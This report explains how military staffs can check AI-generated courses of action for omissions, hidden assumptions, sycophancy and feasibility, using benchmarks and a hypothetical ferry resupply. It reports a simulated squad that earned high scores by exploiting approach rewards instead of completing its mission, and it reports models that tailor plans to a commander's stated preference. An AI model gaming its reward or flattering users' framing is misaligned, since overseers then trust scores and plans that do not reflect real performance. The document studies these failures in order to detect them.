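# Judging AI-generated courses of action for novelty, feasibility and adversary response

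## Courses of action, the machines that propose them, and what a review must decide

A course of action (COA) is one possible way for a military force to accomplish a mission. It states who does what, when, where and why, and to a limited extent how. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), the alliance's planning manual in force since June, describes a COA as the employment of specific forces and capabilities in a sequence of actions within an assigned area. Commanders usually want more than one COA to choose from. Each is an outline, and planners write the full plan from the one the commander chooses.

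The staff are the officers who analyse the problem and prepare these outlines. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) attributes this arrangement to the volume of information. No commander can absorb the intelligence, the condition of friendly forces, the terrain and the supply position at once, so each section of the staff handles part of it and passes its judgement up to the commander. Software has begun to do some of this work. In an Air Force trial that Richards and Arrington describe, an AI system produced options in under a minute, while human planners took about 19 minutes. Someone still has to decide whether the options are any good, and that has not become faster.

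### From mission analysis to the commander's choice

Planning begins when a higher command issues a directive. The staff and commander then go through five steps before anyone writes the full plan:

1. In mission analysis, the staff defines the problem, its facts and limits, and its planning assumptions, which are things that nobody knows to be true but that the plan treats as true so that work can continue.
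2. In COA development, the staff considers what the adversary might do, sketches several options of its own, and repairs or drops any that fail a short set of pass-or-fail screening tests.
3. In COA analysis, specialists examine each option from their own side of the work and, if time permits, the staff wargames it, stepping through action, enemy reaction and counteraction.
4. In validation and comparison, the staff weighs the options against the commander's criteria and the enemy's likely moves, and recommends one.
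5. In the decision, the commander accepts an option as it stands, changes it, merges it with another or sends the staff back for a new one.

Park, Shim and Kim (2026), defence researchers in South Korea, divide the work into only four steps in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, because they have no separate step for comparison.

A machine planner is any software that proposes COAs, so it fits naturally in the second step. Officers who write an option themselves have usually just finished the mission analysis and remember which facts were firm and which they had to assume, but an officer who receives a finished option from a machine has no such memory.

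### Options from text and options from search

Park and colleagues separate older programs, which apply rules that experts wrote, from newer ones, which learn from data. It matters more to a reviewer whether a program first produced an option by writing text or by running a search.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next. Given an order, an intelligence summary and a list of available units, it can write one or more courses of action in the expected military format. It can process more documents than any officer could read in the same time. But a model trained on thousands of orders and manuals can also reproduce the form of a competent order, with its phases, main effort and list of risks, even when the content is unsound. Figures of unclear origin are now a bigger problem than bad arithmetic, since current models can calculate and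 can use other software to do it for them. One paragraph may contain a march time that the model worked out, a bridge's load limit that it copied from an old survey, and a fuel figure that it filled in because the documents gave none. All three are presented the same way, so the reviewer can tell them apart only by checking where each one came from.

To build a search planner, designers simulate a battlefield, specify the moves each unit can make, and assign points to the results they want. The program then tries moves repeatedly and keeps those that raise the score. In reinforcement learning, a common method, the program observes the state of the simulation (such as the positions of both sides), picks an action, receives a reward, and gradually adjusts its rule for picking actions to increase the expected total reward.

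The appeal of using machines to generate COAs is that they can test so many. *SCEPTER*, a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, looks for "novel and surprising" COAs by simulating engagements of up to 10,000 actors at 10,000 to 100,000 times real speed. DARPA acknowledges that people can check only a small number of the results, so a few of the best performers go on to more detailed simulators and human review. An option that reaches a reviewer has already outperformed many others in simulation, which makes it look stronger than one that a single officer devised.

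It has, however, beaten them at the scoring. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) reports an unusually clear case from a prototype at the US Military Academy at West Point. Corbett tasked a simulated squad of about ten soldiers with destroying an enemy squad of similar size in a digital version of a desert training village. Destroying the enemy squad earned 5 points and each kill earned 0.45, with penalties for friendly losses. In three of the five training variants, the squad averaged between 7.75 and 8.66 points without killing anyone.

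Corbett blames training that settled too early on a path that was better only than similar ones. The rewards suggest why that path scored well. Apart from kills, only moving closer to the enemy earned points, 0.002 each time, and an episode could run for 5,000 steps. The squad had apparently learned to score rather well by approaching, so a reader who saw only the score would have mistaken these runs for the successful ones.

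The simulation also did not let soldiers take cover inside buildings or call for artillery, both of which matter in a village fight. A squad that won in the simulation therefore won under different conditions from those of a real battle. Corbett still sees some use in the output for estimating movement times and engagement ranges, which seems fair because the simulator does represent those quantities.

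Designers can combine the two kinds of planner. In the system Park and colleagues propose, a language model interprets the higher command's plan, and wargaming models suited to each level of command help develop the options. A reviewer of such a system faces both problems, because the search may exploit a gap in the simulation and the language model may then write up the result persuasively.

### What armed forces are using in 2026

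The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, launched a system called Agent Network in June 2026. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the official announcement, describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". AI.mil, the department's AI site, gives the system's range as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. Agent Network does not select or strike targets. The department promises rigorous testing and says that commanders remain in charge of every decision, so they and their staffs must judge the options the agents produce.

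ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, is a more everyday tool. In August 2026 the Department of War added it to GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform, and named planning and logistics among the unclassified, document-heavy work it should support. The department built the service for a workforce of more than three million. According to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), the same portal offers Google's Gemini, and an official expected people to pick whichever model they preferred for a task. A planner with an account can ask for three COAs as easily as for a memo summary.

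NATO has the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product that connects command systems and can run AI models from different suppliers. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that the system reached that status on 22 June and is cleared for the alliance's classified network. In the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, the Joint Warfare Centre used it to automate the scripting of events and the responses of the opposing force. That is a different task from writing a commander's options, and Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026) explicitly distinguishes Maven from a "black box" AI system. A headquarters that has Maven is therefore not necessarily using a machine to draft its COAs. Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of a NATO headquarters then waiting to receive the system, told the defence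 publisher Janes (2026) in March that users were "at the foothills" of understanding what it could do. American use is broader, with more than 100,000 personnel using the system according to a Pentagon official cited in September in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

It is difficult for outsiders to judge how well any of these systems plans because, according to Park and colleagues, security rules and commercial secrecy keep most technical details and test results from the public. The Pentagon office behind Agent Network became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. Officials say its mission and existing programmes continue (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026), but Vincent reported that experts were pressing for the kind of public information the office used to supply (*Questions about DOD's frontier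 AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026).

### A port that needs 400 tonnes

In a hypothetical case, the enemy has cut off a friendly port that needs 400 tonnes of supplies within 72 hours. The staff asks a machine planner for an option, and it proposes "a night run" by twelve ferries.

| Element of the night run | Figure |
|---|---|
| Requirement | 400 tonnes within 72 hours |
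| Vessels | 12 ferries |
| Cargo | 40 tonnes per ferry |
| Loading | 10 hours |
| Distance | 310 nautical miles |
| Speed | 9 knots (nautical miles per hour) |
| Unloading | 2 berths, 4 hours for each ferry |

The conventional option is two naval ships with an escort.

The night run has obvious appeal. Twelve ferries can carry 480 tonnes, a fifth more than the port needs. The cargo travels in twelve hulls instead of two, so losing one would not mean losing half the cargo. The name suggests concealment, and a commander can explain the plan in one sentence. An officer who hears it for the first time may well say "that's good", which could mean at least four different things.

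### Four questions about one option

It could mean that the option reads well. A clear description matters because subordinates have to understand an order before they can carry it out, but it doesn't make a bad idea good. Machine planners write clearly with little effort, so clear prose is now weaker evidence of sound planning than it was when muddled writing often came from muddled thinking. Distrusting all machine output isn't the answer either. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) lists distrust of valid machine output as a risk of automated staff work, along with automation bias, the habit of following machine advice that is wrong.

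The officer might instead mean that the night run differs from the other option being considered. It does, in the type of vessel, the number of hulls and how the cargo is protected. NATO calls this property exclusivity, and many planners call such an option distinguishable. It matters because three versions of one scheme would give the commander no real choice. The comparison covers only the options being considered, so the night run would differ from the two naval ships just as much if another headquarters had sent ferries to another port last year.

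An option such as the night run is novel if it is absent from the relevant plans, doctrine and history, but calling it novel means little until someone says which of these they searched. Descriptions of the machines make novelty easy to confuse with diversity, which is how much the options differ from one another. SCEPTER seeks "novel" COAs, while DARPA's DISCORD, a newer programme that invited proposals in May 2026, seeks "genuinely diverse strategies" in place of a single optimised answer. A machine could produce a portfolio of very different methods that are all old, or a dozen small variations on something nobody has tried.

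Finally, the officer might mean that the night run would work. That depends on ships, hours, weather and the enemy, so it can't be judged from the text alone. NATO doctrine has separate tests for feasibility and exclusivity, but none for novelty.

Each of the four answers can change while the other three stay the same, so all sixteen combinations of yes and no are possible. A good editor can make an option's description clear without changing its content. The option is no longer distinct if the staff adds a near-copy to the table, and no longer new if an archivist finds the same scheme in an old exercise file. It may no longer work if the enemy moves a missile battery within range of the route.

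Even if the night run turned out to be new, versions with ten, twelve and fourteen ferries would be new as well, and the commander would still be choosing among variants of one idea. A scheme may also be absent from the record because earlier planners thought of it, saw at once that it would fail, and never wrote it down. Reviewers can also choose a worse option over a sound one because it is better written.

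An option can be sound without being new. Supplying a port with two escorted naval ships is an old method, but that is no defect if they arrive in time with the cargo. The method's long record helps, because crews have practised it and planners know roughly what tends to go wrong. NATO does encourage originality in COA development, with the aim of producing "the least predictable feasible COAs". But an unpredictable option is worth having only if the force can carry it out. Its unpredictability also depends on what the enemy expects rather than on whether the method is new, since an enemy may fail to expect a well-documented method or may be prepared for one with no precedent.

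## Finding omissions and hidden assumptions

The best recent evidence on machine planning suggests looking for what a course of action (COA) leaves out before checking what it contains, such as the night run's twelve ferries, 310 nautical miles and two berths. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on mission analysis, the first step of planning. The models wrote no COAs, but every COA rests on a mission analysis, and a fact left out there is unlikely to come back later.

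### What twenty models left out

Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises set in real countries. For each, they assembled a packet of ten to twelve documents like those a staff would receive, including an intelligence summary, the initiating order and the commander's first guidance. They left gaps on purpose, so some reports are unconfirmed and some figures contradict each other. They also listed 1,257 items, most of them findings a competent staff would reach and the rest specific mistakes it would avoid. Each model read a packet and wrote a brief, which the researchers cut off at 3,000 words. Another model, GPT-5.6, then marked every item.

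A critically important finding is worth 9 points, an important one 5 and a minor one 2. A brief loses 5 points for a recoverable mistake and 9 for a critical one. The score is:

score = (points for findings made − points lost to mistakes) ÷ points for all possible findings

A crisis might have three findings, worth 9, 5 and 2 points, and one critical mistake to avoid. A brief that makes the first two findings and avoids the mistake scores 14/16, or 0.875. If a brief makes all three findings but also makes the mistake, it scores 7/16, or 0.44.

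The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right and scored 0.574. The weakest, Gemma 4 31B, got 38% right. Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, the briefs contained 58% of the findings that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that required combining several facts, and 33% of those that no document stated and a planner would have to infer. Every model showed the same decline. Giving five of the models more time to reason changed their scores by at most 0.08 and did not always raise them.

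The models were good at carrying forward limits already set in the documents (72%), but poor at working out what information the commander would need for later decisions (31%). They made only 42% of the expected findings about assumptions.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted nearly 32,000 missed findings by keywords in the grader's explanations. About 60% were omissions and 8% were incomplete, while fewer than 2% involved incorrect or unsupported content. The keywords could not classify another 28%. The high share of omissions may partly reflect the test itself, because a test that asks whether a finding is present will record most failures as absences. Each model's briefs also contained an average of three to five of the listed mistakes, about two of them critical. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest mistakes but came fifth overall, so a model that makes few errors may still leave a lot out.

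One failed item shows how an omission can get past a careful reader. In the Gulf Guardian crisis, the United States prepares to protect civilians in Cuba. One document lists seven governments that might help and what each could offer. Britain, for example, already has a patrol in the Caribbean, and the Bahamas is willing to take in Cubans. The item required the brief to name these governments and the UN refugee agency. Claude Opus 5 cited the relevant paragraph three times but wrote only of "willing regional partners", and its section on known facts didn't mention partners. The grader failed the item, and the brief lost five points. A reviewer who checked the citations would have found nothing wrong with them, but an officer told to telephone the embassies wouldn't have known which ones to call. Another of the model's three briefs on the same crisis named all seven governments, so the word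 limit doesn't explain the omission.

The study has no human baseline, so it is unknown whether 62% is worse than a human staff would do. Four qualified planners who graded a sample of the briefs agreed with one another only moderately (0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The counts of mistakes are less reliable than the counts of omissions. Where most of the planners agreed on whether a brief had made a critical mistake, they found the mistake in 9% of cases, while the automated grader found it in 45%. The researchers attribute the low agreement on these items to confusing wording, because a "pass" meant that the mistake was present. They corrected thirteen items before the main test.

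The word limit also explains some of the omissions, since GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 0.078 without it. The test covers a single step of American planning. Three of its four authors work for Scale AI, which sells AI planning tools to the military and so has a stake in how buyers measure such tools. But they have released every packet, brief and verdict for others to check.

A staff therefore shouldn't treat 62% as the quality of its own system. But whatever the exact percentages, the Cuban example shows that a model can write a fluent, well-cited text and still leave out a fact that was in the source it was given, and rereading the text won't reveal that fact.

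### Writing the list before reading the option

The reviewer should write down a basis for comparison before reading the option, because a finished plan draws attention to the topics it covers. Someone who has just read about twelve ferries will think of questions about ferries, and may never ask whether the port needs medicine before fuel.

The rules that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues set for their items work for a staff too. Each item covers one claim, has a yes-or-no answer that a grader can find in the text, and cites the document or doctrine behind it. They excluded vague tests of completeness. A list for the port, drawn only from the directive and the mission analysis, might ask whether the option establishes:

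- which supplies make up the 400 tonnes, and which must arrive first
- whether the 72 hours end when the last ship arrives or when it has finished unloading
- who confirmed the state of the berths, and when
- what the enemy can see and hit along the route
- who will crew the ships, and whether the commander can order them to sail
- the last moment at which the commander can call the ships back, and what information that decision requires
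- what the port does if only half the cargo arrives

The night run leaves all of these questions open. For instance, it gives a number of berths without a source or date. The questions about recall and partial delivery deserve extra time because they concern later decisions, where the models did worst.

The experts wrote between 74 and 170 items for each crisis, too many for a staff to check in an hour. They rated 484 of the 1,257 items as critically important, meaning the analysis fails without them. A short list should start with items of that kind.

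Some gaps are in the request itself. "Within 72 hours" is ambiguous, and a machine planner may pick one meaning without mentioning the other. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, gave four models 30 business problems and had people clear up the ambiguities. The advice improved at every level of management, most of all in how well it kept to the stated constraints. The study didn't cover military problems, but a staff loses little by settling what the deadline means before it asks for an option.

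### Separating facts, assumptions and inferences

After finishing the list, the reviewer reads the option and labels each claim as a fact, a planning assumption or an inference. A fact has a source that someone can check. An inference follows from other claims, so it can be no more certain than they are.

NATO planners use a similar layout, with columns for a fact, what they deduce from it and what they should do about it. In the manual's example, existing seaports can handle only limited traffic, so they are inadequate for the rapid arrival of large heavy forces. Planners should therefore send people ahead to expand the ports, and have alternatives ready.

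Machine-written text tends to blur these labels. In another of the ten crises, the intelligence summary attributes an attack to an Iranian proxy with moderate confidence, and a brief loses points if it treats this as confirmed. By the automated grader's count, the models made 44% of the possible mistakes in the part of the analysis on known facts, compared with 27% overall.

Suppose the staff traces the night run's claims and gets this result:

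| Claim | Label | What the staff found |
|---|---|---|
| The port needs 400 tonnes within 72 hours | Fact | The directive sets the requirement |
| Twelve ferries are available | Assumption | A shipping register lists them, but nobody has asked the owners |
| Two berths can unload ferries | Assumption | The number comes from a survey made before the enemy cut off the port |
| Each ferry takes 4 hours to unload | Inference | The machine used the port's peacetime rate |
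| Darkness will hide the ferries | Inference | The only support is the name "night run" |
| The enemy will not attack ferries | Assumption | The option never mentions it |

The claim about darkness is wrong. At 9 knots, 310 nautical miles takes more than 34 hours, so the ferries will spend many hours at sea in daylight, without the protection implied by the name.

The item in the last row is harder to find because no sentence states it. The reviewer finds it only by asking what would have to be true for all twelve slow, unescorted ships to arrive. The same question works for an option that came from a search. If the simulator cannot represent something, the option depends on the unstated assumption that it doesn't matter. Corbett's simulator, for example, had no way for soldiers to take cover inside buildings.

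NATO requires each assumption that remains to be logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. Planners must never use an assumption to remove a critical problem, such as an adversary's capabilities, or to credit their own side with abilities it doesn't have. Each assumption may also create a risk, and if it turns out to be false, the staff needs a branch plan, an alternative prepared for that case.

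The assumption that the enemy won't attack ferries fails this test, because planning can continue without it. Its only effect is to remove the hardest part of the problem. The assumption that the port has two berths is realistic for a small port, but if the port still has a working radio, the staff can ask. An assumption stops being necessary once someone can replace it with a fact in time, and reviewers should expect many of a machine's assumptions to be unnecessary for this reason.

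### Assumptions that carry the plan

A sizeable plan contains dozens of assumptions, most of which don't deserve attention. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US armed forces, developed a method for picking out the ones that do. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) presents the method mainly as a way to improve existing plans, so it suits a reviewer who has just received a finished option.

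The reviewer supposes that an assumption is false and asks what would change. If the plan would have to change significantly, the assumption is important, or "load-bearing" in the vocabulary of Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*. The reviewer then asks whether the assumption is vulnerable, meaning that something could plausibly happen before the plan ends that would make it false. The assumptions to worry about are those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

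If only one berth at the port works, the plan fails. Delivering 400 tonnes takes only ten of the twelve ferries, but at four hours each, those ten would occupy a single berth for 40 hours. That leaves 32 hours for loading and the voyage, and the voyage alone takes more than 34. The assumption that both berths work is therefore load-bearing, and in a port under attack it is also vulnerable.

One assumption is that all twelve ferries will sail. An engine could easily break down, but the plan would still work with ten. Another is that the charts are accurate. The plan depends on this, but the seabed is unlikely to change in three days. Neither assumption needs much of the commander's time.

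For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, Dewar and colleagues recommend a signpost, which is an event or threshold that shows the assumption is weakening. They also recommend shaping actions, which are meant to keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. In Dewar's example, taking an unreliable car to a garage is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action.

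| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two berths can unload ferries | The port reports damage, or misses a scheduled report | Station repair crews at both berths | Load the cargo so that small boats can take it ashore |
| The enemy will not attack ferries | A missile battery moves within range, or drones follow a ferry | Disable the coastal radar before sailing | Keep the two naval ships and their escort ready |

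A signpost has to be unambiguous, and the enemy must not be able to fake it. A single ferry reaching the port unharmed therefore can't serve as one, because the enemy may be ignoring ferries, or it may have let one through in the hope of catching twelve later.

Dewar also explains why an unusual option needs more of this work than a familiar one. A company that answers a competitor by rebuilding its factories in a novel way takes on uncertainties that its original analysis did not cover, such as whether the equipment will arrive. Similarly, staff who wrote their mission analysis with naval ships in mind had no reason to ask whether civilian crews would agree to sail, so they have not examined that question for the ferries.

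Most of the evidence that the method works comes from its developers. Dewar reports that a typical application finds at least one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In 1987, for example, the team noticed that a proposed military doctrine assumed the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons, and the doctrine's writers changed it. But nobody ran a matching plan without the method for comparison, and Dewar and colleagues accept that they can't prove its value in the short term. They designed it for Army planning as far as 30 years ahead, so using it on a three-day operation is an adaptation, though the questions are quick enough to ask.

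One of Dewar's suggestions is for the team to show its list to an outsider with a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions it could think of. This takes almost no effort and invites the outsider to add one that seems too obvious to mention. A premortem, in which people imagine that the plan has failed and explain why, can also draw out such assumptions.

### Running the planner again

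A regeneration test helps show which parts of the request affected an option. The reviewer changes one thing in the request, runs the planner again and checks whether the option changes as it should. Reading the option alone can't show this, because the berths may have shaped the whole plan, or the planner may have selected ferries first and added the berths to the text afterwards.

The unchanged request has to be run first, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models available at the time to advise a president in a crisis over Taiwan. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt in each simulation and scored the difference in meaning between every pair, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for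 unrelated ones. Texts that differed only in synonyms scored 0.08 on average, and the researchers treated 0.25 or more as a real difference in meaning. Each of the five models gave answers that differed in substance from one another.

In one pair of GPT-4 answers, which scored 0.73, the first answer withdrew a damaged destroyer for repairs and held back further personnel. The second put $200 million into automated defences and allowed crews to use non-lethal force. Answers varied less, but still varied, when the researchers set the models' randomness to zero and only reworded the prompt.

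Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have the same problem. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put every question to each of eight later models five times. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose among five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. All five answers matched on only 43% of the prompts, and at least four matched on 67%. The researchers shuffled the options on each run, so some of the disagreement may reflect their order.

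A commander who asks for three courses of action wants them to differ, and a hard problem may have several good answers, so variation between runs isn't always a fault. The reviewer should therefore compare the runs' factual assumptions. Proposals to use ferries and aircraft may both be sound, but if one run assumes two working berths and another assumes three, at least one of them is wrong. Reruns can also expose omissions, as when one of Claude Opus 5's briefs named the seven governments that another had left out.

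Once the reviewer knows how much the answers vary on their own, the changes can begin:

| Change to the request | What should happen |
|---|---|
| One working berth instead of two | The planner changes the method, or warns that the cargo will be late |
| A different name for the operation | Nothing beyond the normal variation |
| The commander prefers ferries, or prefers naval ships | The recommendation may change, but the berths, travel times, threats and assumptions stay the same |

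The reviewer should write down the expected result before each run, because almost any change is easy to explain afterwards. Jensen and colleagues ran into this difficulty when seven of their eight models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea. That could be a prejudice or a reasonable view of North Korea's position, and the researchers acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between the two.

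Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when the prompt had them reason in Japanese instead of English. This result is easier to judge than others because the language a staff works in shouldn't affect whether a strike is recommended. A multinational headquarters could easily include language among the irrelevant changes it tests.

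With only a few runs of each version of a request, a reviewer can detect only large effects. If the planner recommends ferries in all five runs of the original request and in one of five after a change, a gap that wide would arise by chance only about one time in twenty. A fall from four runs to two would arise by chance about half the time, so the reviewer can conclude very little from it. Running five versions of the request five times each takes less than half an hour, at under a minute per run. Reading the 25 resulting options takes much longer, so it helps to have the planner put its facts and assumptions in a fixed table that an officer can compare line by line.

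An option can pass these tests and still be unsound, because a model can leave out the same thing every time. A failure is more informative. If the night run stays exactly the same after the port loses a berth, the planner didn't use the berths in its reasoning, even if its explanation mentions them.

### When the planner knows what the commander wants

The test with the commander's preference checks for sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user despite evidence that the user is wrong. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) distinguishes an especially relevant form, framing sycophancy, in which a model accepts the user's description of the problem uncritically and so leaves flawed assumptions uncorrected. A commander who asks for "a ferry plan that gets past the blockade" has assumed that ferries can get past it, and a sycophantic planner will work out the details without questioning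 that assumption.

When Ozturk Birim and colleagues gave four models flawed instructions from a manager, some challenged the faulty assumption and others went along with it. A staff can't assume that its own model would challenge one, and if its portal offers several models, the response may depend on which one an officer opens.

How a wrong idea is presented to a model also matters. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), researchers added wrong suggestions to exercises. Average performance fell by 11% and 7% in two versions of the experiment, and by 34% when the suggestion came with a justification taken from another model's wrong answer. A staff can accidentally recreate that last condition by pasting one model's argument for the night run into a second model and asking whether it agrees. It is safer to give the second model only the facts and compare the two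 models' answers.

Commanders are entitled to influence a plan, which makes the test harder to interpret. NATO expects them to identify which risks they accept and which they don't. If a commander would rather risk ferries than warships, that is a legitimate choice and a good planner should respect it. But the commander's preference doesn't change how many berths work or how far a missile can fly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of methods for testing AI, recommends varying the user's stated position and measuring agreement separately from correctness. For the port, the reviewer would do one set of runs in which the commander favours ferries, one in which the commander favours naval ships, and one with no stated preference. If the AI's estimate of the missile threat falls whenever the commander favours ferries, the reviewer has found sycophancy.

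Some evidence suggests that the danger is smaller than it sounds. In the experiment behind *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the standard model used measurably sycophantic language, yet people who consulted it made more accurate choices on average where a correct answer existed. Their choices also became more alike, although flattery might be expected to push people further towards their own first opinions. Making the model more sycophantic weakened that effect. The paper leaves open the possibility of harm in other settings. A headquarters could well be one, since a junior officer may already be reluctant to contradict the commander and would now also face a machine-written plan that agrees with the commander. The staff can reduce the risk by withholding the commander's preference until the planner has listed its facts and assumptions.

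## Checking feasibility

Once the facts and assumptions are in a table, the reviewer can check whether the force can carry out the option. A COA has to pass five screening tests before it reaches the commander. Feasibility is the easiest of the five to check with arithmetic, but the reviewer needs evidence for the other four as well, because a well-written option can seem to pass them all on its wording alone.

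### How the manuals word the tests

The U.S. Army, the Marine Corps and NATO use nearly the same names for their tests of a COA. The Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a reference guide for staffs, calls a COA valid if it is feasible, acceptable, suitable, distinguishable and complete. The Marine Corps uses the same five words. NATO uses "exclusivity" instead of distinguishability and adds "compliance" to completeness. The definitions differ more, as shown by comparing NATO's manual with *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, a short summary for officers from the Marine Corps Association.

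| Test | NATO | Marine Corps summary |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Possible with the time, space and resources likely to be available, and fits the operating environment | Accomplishes the mission with the available time, space and resources |
| Acceptable | Worth the expected cost in forces, resources, casualties, collateral effects, social impact and media reaction | Worth the cost |
| Suitable | Accomplishes the mission and follows the planning guidance | Accomplishes the task and purpose |
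| Distinguishable | Varied enough to show how its advantages and disadvantages compare | Differs from the other COAs |
| Complete | Answers who, what, when, where, why and, to a limited extent, how; applies allied doctrine appropriately | Addresses all the tasks |

Some of these differences could change a verdict. An officer using NATO's wording could accept the twelve ferries in the shipping register as "likely to be available", while the Marine wording, read literally, requires them to be available. NATO also has a doctrine clause, which the Marine summary lacks. An unusual option might fail that clause, although the word "appropriate" is open to interpretation.

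NATO's current edition took effect on 17 June 2026 and replaced one that holders must now destroy. A language model trained before then may still reproduce the old text, so a staff that wants a machine planner to apply the tests should supply the current wording. The Army guide is dated 7 December 2020. For joint US operations, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* names JP 5-0, *Joint Planning*, as the keystone manual. The Lightning Press' *The Joint Forces Operations & Doctrine SMARTbook*, a commercial guide updated for 2023, drew on the December 2020 edition of JP 5-0. Access to the full list of joint publications requires logging in with a military identity card, so a staff should confirm the edition there rather than rely on a guidebook or a language model.

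US joint doctrine is official advice, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library* describes the commander's judgement as "paramount in all situations". A commander may therefore go ahead with an option that fails a test, but should know that it failed.

### What counts as passing

To pass an option as suitable, the reviewer needs a result in the same units as the mission. For the port, that means 400 tonnes of supplies ashore by hour 72, in the sequence the port needs. A language model receives the directive in its prompt, so it can easily restate it as a prediction by writing that the ferries "will restore the port's supplies within 72 hours". The reviewer can cross out every such sentence and check whether the rest still adds up to 400 tonnes.

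Checking feasibility requires quantities, a source for each one, and a total. The night run includes the number of ferries, their load, their speed and the unloading time, and every figure looks reasonable, but the total hours are missing. Phrases such as "using available shipping" and "within port capacity" are also suspicious, because they state the result of a calculation that perhaps nobody did.

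For acceptability, the reviewer needs an estimate of the losses, the reasoning behind it, and a limit that the commander has actually set. A paragraph that calls the risk moderate and promises to reduce it can make an option seem acceptable, but it doesn't meet this requirement. In the Army guide, moderate risk means that the force only partly achieves its objectives, and high risk means that it can't achieve the critical ones. According to the guide, planners are usually comfortable identifying risk to the force and need to concentrate on risk to the mission. Losing three ferries is a risk to the mission as well as to the force, because the other nine can carry only 360 tonnes.

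A reviewer can test whether options are distinct by removing their names and adjectives. If a "night run" and a "dawn convoy" use the same ferries, route and berths, they are the same option. An option that uses ferries and one that uses naval ships would still differ.

Completeness is the easiest test to pass through wording alone, at least in NATO's version, because one sentence can state who, what, when, where and why. "Twelve ferries will carry 480 tonnes to the port within 72 hours to keep it supplied" includes all five. The Marine version is harder to pass this way because the reviewer must first list the tasks. Somebody must find crews, load the ferries, guide them into the harbour, unload them and get them home, and the night run assigns nobody to any of these tasks. The models in MA-Bench left out a lot, so a reviewer should expect gaps of this kind.

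The Army guide requires every criterion for comparing options to have a short title, a definition, a unit of measure, a benchmark, and a rule for whether more or less is better. The guide doesn't apply these requirements to screening, but they are useful there too because they prevent vague wording. It accepts "the number of tanks attacking at the decisive point" as a measure of massed force, but rejects "number of platoons" because that doesn't specify when and where the platoons would be, or whether supply platoons count. By the same standard, "tonnes unloaded by hour 72" is a usable measure for the port, unlike "robust resupply".

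The benchmark should come from the mission. The guide's least preferred method is to average the available options, since that only compares them with one another again. This mistake is more tempting with a machine planner because it can produce ten similar options at once. If those options deliver 300 tonnes on average, one that delivers 320 looks good even though the port needs 400.

In Marine Corps University's training course *COA War Game*, an option that passes all five tests must also meet the commander's own criteria, which might include speed, limits on casualties or ease of supplying the force.

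### Which checks are arithmetic

Most feasibility checks combine a calculation with at least one judgement about the figures that go into it.

| Check | What the reviewer calculates | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Loading, voyage and unloading against 72 hours | Whether peacetime unloading rates will hold under attack |
| Distance | Hours needed for 310 nautical miles at 9 knots | How wide a detour the enemy's missiles require |
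| Fuel | Consumption over 620 nautical miles there and back, plus waiting, against the ferries' tanks | How much reserve to keep |
| Capacity | Tonnes per ferry, and ferries per berth | Whether both berths will stay open |
| Weather | Forecast wave height against the ferries' limit | How far to trust the forecast, and whether to sail above the limit |

The night run gives no figures for fuel or weather, so the reviewer can't yet pass it or fail it on those grounds.

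A simple-looking figure may also depend on several unstated conditions. In the Army guide's example, a division commander assumes that a battalion from the United States will be available in 30 days. That depends on preparation, loading and travel time, usable ports and airfields, good weather and what the enemy does on the way. Likewise, "twelve ferries are available" means that twelve seaworthy ferries, with fuel and willing crews, will be at the right quay when loading starts.

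A reviewer can avoid much of the argument about inputs by first running the calculation with the most favourable ones that anyone can defend. If the option still misses the deadline, it fails, whichever inputs are right. If it passes, the reviewer runs the calculation again with the worst plausible inputs. If the option still meets the deadline, the disagreement about inputs doesn't matter for this test. If it passes the first run but fails the second, the reviewer needs to use judgement and should tell the commander which input decides the result.

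No calculation can prove that an option will work. NATO's estimate of whether forces can deploy in time starts from their "assumed readiness", and the Army guide describes judging military risk as "more an art than an exact science". An option that succeeds in a wargame still needs the calculations, since NATO states that wargaming results neither validate nor invalidate a COA.

### The port, hour by hour

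If all the ferries load at the same time and sail together, the calculation for the port is:

finish time = loading time + (distance ÷ speed) + (rounds of unloading × hours per ferry)

The number of rounds is the number of ferries divided by the number of berths, rounded up.

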